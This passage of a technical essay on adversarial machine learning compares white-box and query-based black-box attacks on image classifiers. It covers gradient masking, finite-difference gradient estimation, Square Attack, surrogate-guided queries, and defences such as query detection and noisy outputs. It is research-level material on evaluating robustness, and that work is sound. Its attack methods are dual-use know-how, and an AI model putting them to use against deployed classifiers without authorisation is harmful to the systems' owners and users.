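where s is the neuron's weighted input and σ is the logistic sigmoid. They don't specify the gradient for FGSM, but it was presumably the same one. The white-box curve would then depend on an invented slope, which may be a poor guide to the neurons that an attack could switch. The slope is 0.25 at s = 0 but only about 0.00005 at s = 5, so a neuron with an input of 5 has almost no influence on the attack. Yet if 784 weights have an average size of 0.1, a change of 0.1 to every pixel can move that input by up to 7.8, enough to switch the neuron off.

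Their white-box R is therefore an upper limit on the R that the best white-box attack would reach. The true gap may not be wider than the measured one, because a better attack could also be run on the substitute and might lower both values. But their finding that the black-box attack approaches the white-box attack applies to FGSM with this invented slope, not to the best white-box attack.

Such a curve can be very wrong for larger binary networks. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, ran 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255. A VGG-16 with binary weights and activations kept 78.01% accuracy (R = 0.87). Twenty random starts reduced this to 59.26% (R = 0.66), while an ordinary VGG-16 fell almost to zero with a single start. PGD images transferred from an ordinary network fooled the binary networks more often than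 white-box PGD did.

Gupta and Ajanthan blame the scale of the output scores more than the activations. If the true label's score is 120 above the next, the next label's probability is about 10⁻⁵², which the computer rounds to zero because it is too small for an ordinary 32-bit number. The cross-entropy gradient then becomes zero, so its sign gives the attack no direction. Dividing all the scores by 20 reduces the difference to 6 and raises the probability to about 0.0025, without changing any predicted label. They report near-perfect success when the scale is suited to each network.

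*Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) had already raised both problems as possibilities, and described the jumps in the gradient as harder to overcome than the large scores. Li and Merkel's networks have full-precision weights and one hidden layer, so they may not have the problem of large scores. Because the networks have only 100 hidden neurons, a white-box attacker could also attack them without gradients, by calculating how far each neuron is from switching and searching for pixel changes that switch the most useful ones.

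### Checks on a white-box result

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking. One is a black-box attack that beats the white-box attack, and the others are:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget succeed on fewer than 100% of images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images where gradient attacks don't.
- Raising ε doesn't raise the success rate.

No single check is enough to rule out gradient masking. Gupta and Ajanthan's binary ResNet-18 passed the test of raising ε but failed two others, because extra steps didn't strengthen PGD and adversarial images transferred from another model beat it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) compared white-box attacks with SPSA, a query-based attack, and found signs of masking in two published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter.

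The remedy depends on the cause. BPDA handles jumps, and averaging handles randomness. Vanishing gradients can be addressed by rescaling the scores or using a loss based on score differences. Random starts and more steps help with local curvature. Because an evaluator may not know the cause, current practice is to run several gradient attacks and one that uses no gradients. AutoAttack, the combination that Djilani and colleagues used, includes the query-based Square Attack for this reason.

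Researchers also often attack spiking neural networks, whose neurons likewise either fire or don't, with the same invented slope they used in training. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that this can give a false sense of security. It tries several slopes for each image until one succeeds, using FGSM, PGD and two versions of an automatically tuned PGD, and adds Square Attack as a black-box test. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) instead adapts the slope to each neuron's electrical potential. Either method would make Li and Merkel's white-box curve more convincing.

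### Measuring the gradient with queries

A black-box attacker can also match the white-box attack without any substitute, by measuring the target's gradient. Let f(x) be a number the attacker can calculate from the target's output, and let eᵢ be a change of 1 to pixel i alone. For a small δ,

f(x + δeᵢ) ≈ f(x) + δf′ + ½δ²f″ + ⅙δ³f‴

f(x − δeᵢ) ≈ f(x) − δf′ + ½δ²f″ − ⅙δ³f‴

where the derivatives are with respect to pixel i. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels f(x) and the f″ term, and dividing by 2δ gives

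[f(x + δeᵢ) − f(x − δeᵢ)] / 2δ ≈ f′ + ⅙δ²f‴

The left-hand side is the central-difference estimate, and its error shrinks with the square of δ. For f(t) = t³ at t = 1, the true slope is 3. With δ = 0.1, the central-difference estimate is (1.331 − 0.729)/0.2 = 3.01, while the one-sided estimate is (1.331 − 1)/0.1 = 3.31.

One gradient takes two queries per pixel value, so a 784-pixel digit takes 1,568 queries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and takes 6,144, and a 299 × 299 colour photograph takes 536,406. PGD needs a new gradient at every step, so 40 steps on a digit take 62,720 queries.

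Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, tested this attack on targets that return probabilities. For f they used the difference between the two highest scores, which the attacker gets from the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The table gives success rates for one FGSM step with this loss, counting every wrong output, at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

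| Target | True gradient | Estimated gradient | Transfer from another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Model A | 90.1% | 92.9% | 80.8% |
| MNIST, Model C | 76.5% | 86.1% | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 86.8% | 86.0% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 98.5% | 98.9% | 37.7% |

On the MNIST targets, one step along the estimated gradient succeeded more often than one step along the true gradient. By the ordering argument, the single true-gradient step was therefore not the best white-box attack. When Bhagoji and colleagues used many steps, both versions had a 100% success rate on all seven targets, so both values of R were zero. The CIFAR-10 tests with many steps used only 100 images, too few to rule out a gap of two or three points. The MNIST perturbation budget is also large enough that, on a fourth digit classifier, Model D, adding the difference between the average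 images of two classes succeeded 97.1% of the time.

The choice of f made a large difference. With cross-entropy, the estimated gradient succeeded on only 51.6% of images against Model A, compared with 69.2% for the true gradient. Bhagoji and colleagues explain that changing one pixel often left the probability unchanged, so they had to use a much larger δ. A binary network has a similar problem. If a neuron's weighted input is −0.05 and the pixel's weight is 2, a δ of 0.01 changes the input by only 0.02, too little to switch the neuron, and the estimate is zero. A δ of 0.03 switches the neuron, so the estimate reflects a real change in the output without relying on an invented slope.

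### Fewer queries

An attacker can estimate the gradient with fewer queries by changing many pixels at once and measuring the slope in that combined direction. Bhagoji and colleagues used the 100 directions in which digits vary most, found by principal component analysis of similar images. With 200 queries, a one-step attack succeeded 88.1% of the time against Model A, compared with 92.9% with the 1,568 queries needed to estimate the gradient pixel by pixel. Multi-step attacks still had success rates close to 100% with about 8,000 queries.

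Without similar images, the attacker can use random directions. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) gives the estimate as

ĝ = (1/n) Σ [f(x + δΔ) − f(x − δΔ)] / 2δ · Δ

where the sum runs over n random directions Δ, for example with every pixel set to +1 or −1. Each term contains the true slope at a pixel plus interference from the other pixels, and the interference tends to cancel as n grows. For 784 equally important pixels and n = 50, the interference is typically four times as large as the slope, so the estimate has the right sign at only about 60% of pixels.

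Getting 60% of the signs right may be enough for FGSM. In that case, m is 0.40 and ρ = 1 − 2m = 0.20, so 100 queries achieve a fifth of the white-box rise in the loss. *Prior Convictions* (2018) reports that one step fooled more than 60% of images when 20% of the signs were known to be right and the rest were random, which also gives about 60% right in total. Using the same 100 queries to measure 50 single pixels would give exact slopes for those pixels, but FGSM would leave the other 734 unchanged and achieve only 6% of the white-box rise.

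Random search uses no gradient, not even an estimated one. In *Square Attack* (2019), the attacker changes a randomly placed square of the image to the limit of the perturbation budget, queries the target and keeps the change if the true label's lead over the others has shrunk. The squares get smaller as the attack proceeds. The paper reports that the method needed fewer queries and succeeded more often than earlier black-box attacks, and recommends using it alongside white-box attacks on models with masked gradients. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, rates random search as the best approach under a fixed perturbation budget when the target returns all its scores. It finds that gradient estimation does better when the aim is the smallest possible change.

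### Using a substitute to choose the queries

A substitute can suggest better directions than chance. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods is Easy*, combine the two sources of information as follows:

1. The attacker computes the substitute's gradient for the score difference between the target's two leading labels.
2. The attacker moves the image a fixed distance along this gradient and queries the target. If the target's leading label hasn't lost ground, the attacker tries the opposite direction.
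3. If either move helps, the attacker keeps it and returns to step 1.
4. If neither helps, the attacker tries random mixtures of the gradients of all the substitute's class scores until one does, and then returns to step 1.

The attacker projects each new image back into the budget. Lord and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget equal to a typical change of about 0.03 per pixel value, and 2,000 ImageNet photographs that each target classified correctly. A ResNet-152 was the only substitute:

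| Target | Median queries | Success | Success without step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 6 | 99.90% | 58.55% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 99.85% | 75.90% |
| Inception-v3 | 18 | 98.60% | 38.25% |

For VGG-16, R is 0.001, so no white-box attack could lower it by more than 0.001. The ResNet-152 and the VGG-16 have different architectures, and nobody trained either to imitate the other, so closeness between their parameters can't explain this result. The attack succeeds because the attacker tests each suggestion with a query before acting on it. The random mixtures in step 4 also keep the search small. For Inception-v3, they lie in a space of at most 1,000 dimensions, one for each class, instead of 268,203.

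Lord and colleagues conclude that the networks have learned very similar functions. The results without step 4 suggest that the functions are less similar than that, since the substitute's loss gradient alone failed on more than 40% of images against VGG-16, although with four substitutes it failed on only 1.35%. All the targets were ordinary networks. Attacks transfer weakly from ordinary substitutes to adversarially trained targets, which suggests that queries guided this way would be less efficient against such targets, and a robust target may have few adversarial images to find.

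### Limits on query-based attacks

An attacker may not be able to make enough queries, because a company can limit them, charge for them or close an account that sends suspicious ones. Targeted attacks need far more queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) puts earlier targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers at millions of queries per image. Lord and colleagues allowed 10,000 per image. Their median query counts are low, but half of the images needed more queries than the median, which doesn't show how many more. Suya and colleagues describe one case with unlimited queries, in which an encrypted model runs on the attacker's own hardware.

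A defender may also detect the attack by comparing successive queries. In a test reported in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023), Square Attack reduced the target's accuracy to zero with seven queries, but the detector flagged it after two. The detector identified each of the other attacks in at least 98.8% of cases, on average within nine queries.

If the target returns only a label, a small change to a pixel usually changes nothing, so the central difference is zero. The attacker can instead start from an image that already has a wrong label and move it towards the original, staying just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. This takes more queries. In the same tests, the label-only attack HopSkipJump needed 226 queries under the ℓ∞ norm. Another, Opt, needed 1,158 and still left 32.1% accuracy. The comparison is rough, because Square Attack's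 images were more than twice as far from the originals in ℓ2 distance. Suya and colleagues also studied targets that return the scores of a few top labels, and found that even their improved attack on these fell short of the best label-only attacks. They take this as a sign that researchers have neglected such targets, since the scores should help an attacker, who can always ignore them.

*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) proposes adding random noise to the target's answers as a defence, which makes the gradient harder to measure. If each answer contains independent noise with standard deviation s, the central difference has an error of s/(√2 δ). With s and δ both at 0.01, the error is 0.71, which would be larger than most slopes. A larger δ reduces the error from noise but makes the estimate less local. Averaging 100 repeats of each query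 reduces the error to 0.07 but takes 100 times as many queries. An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient without the added noise, so this defence widens the gap between white-box and query-based attacks without making the classifier more robust. It also doesn't stop a transfer attack that sends no queries.
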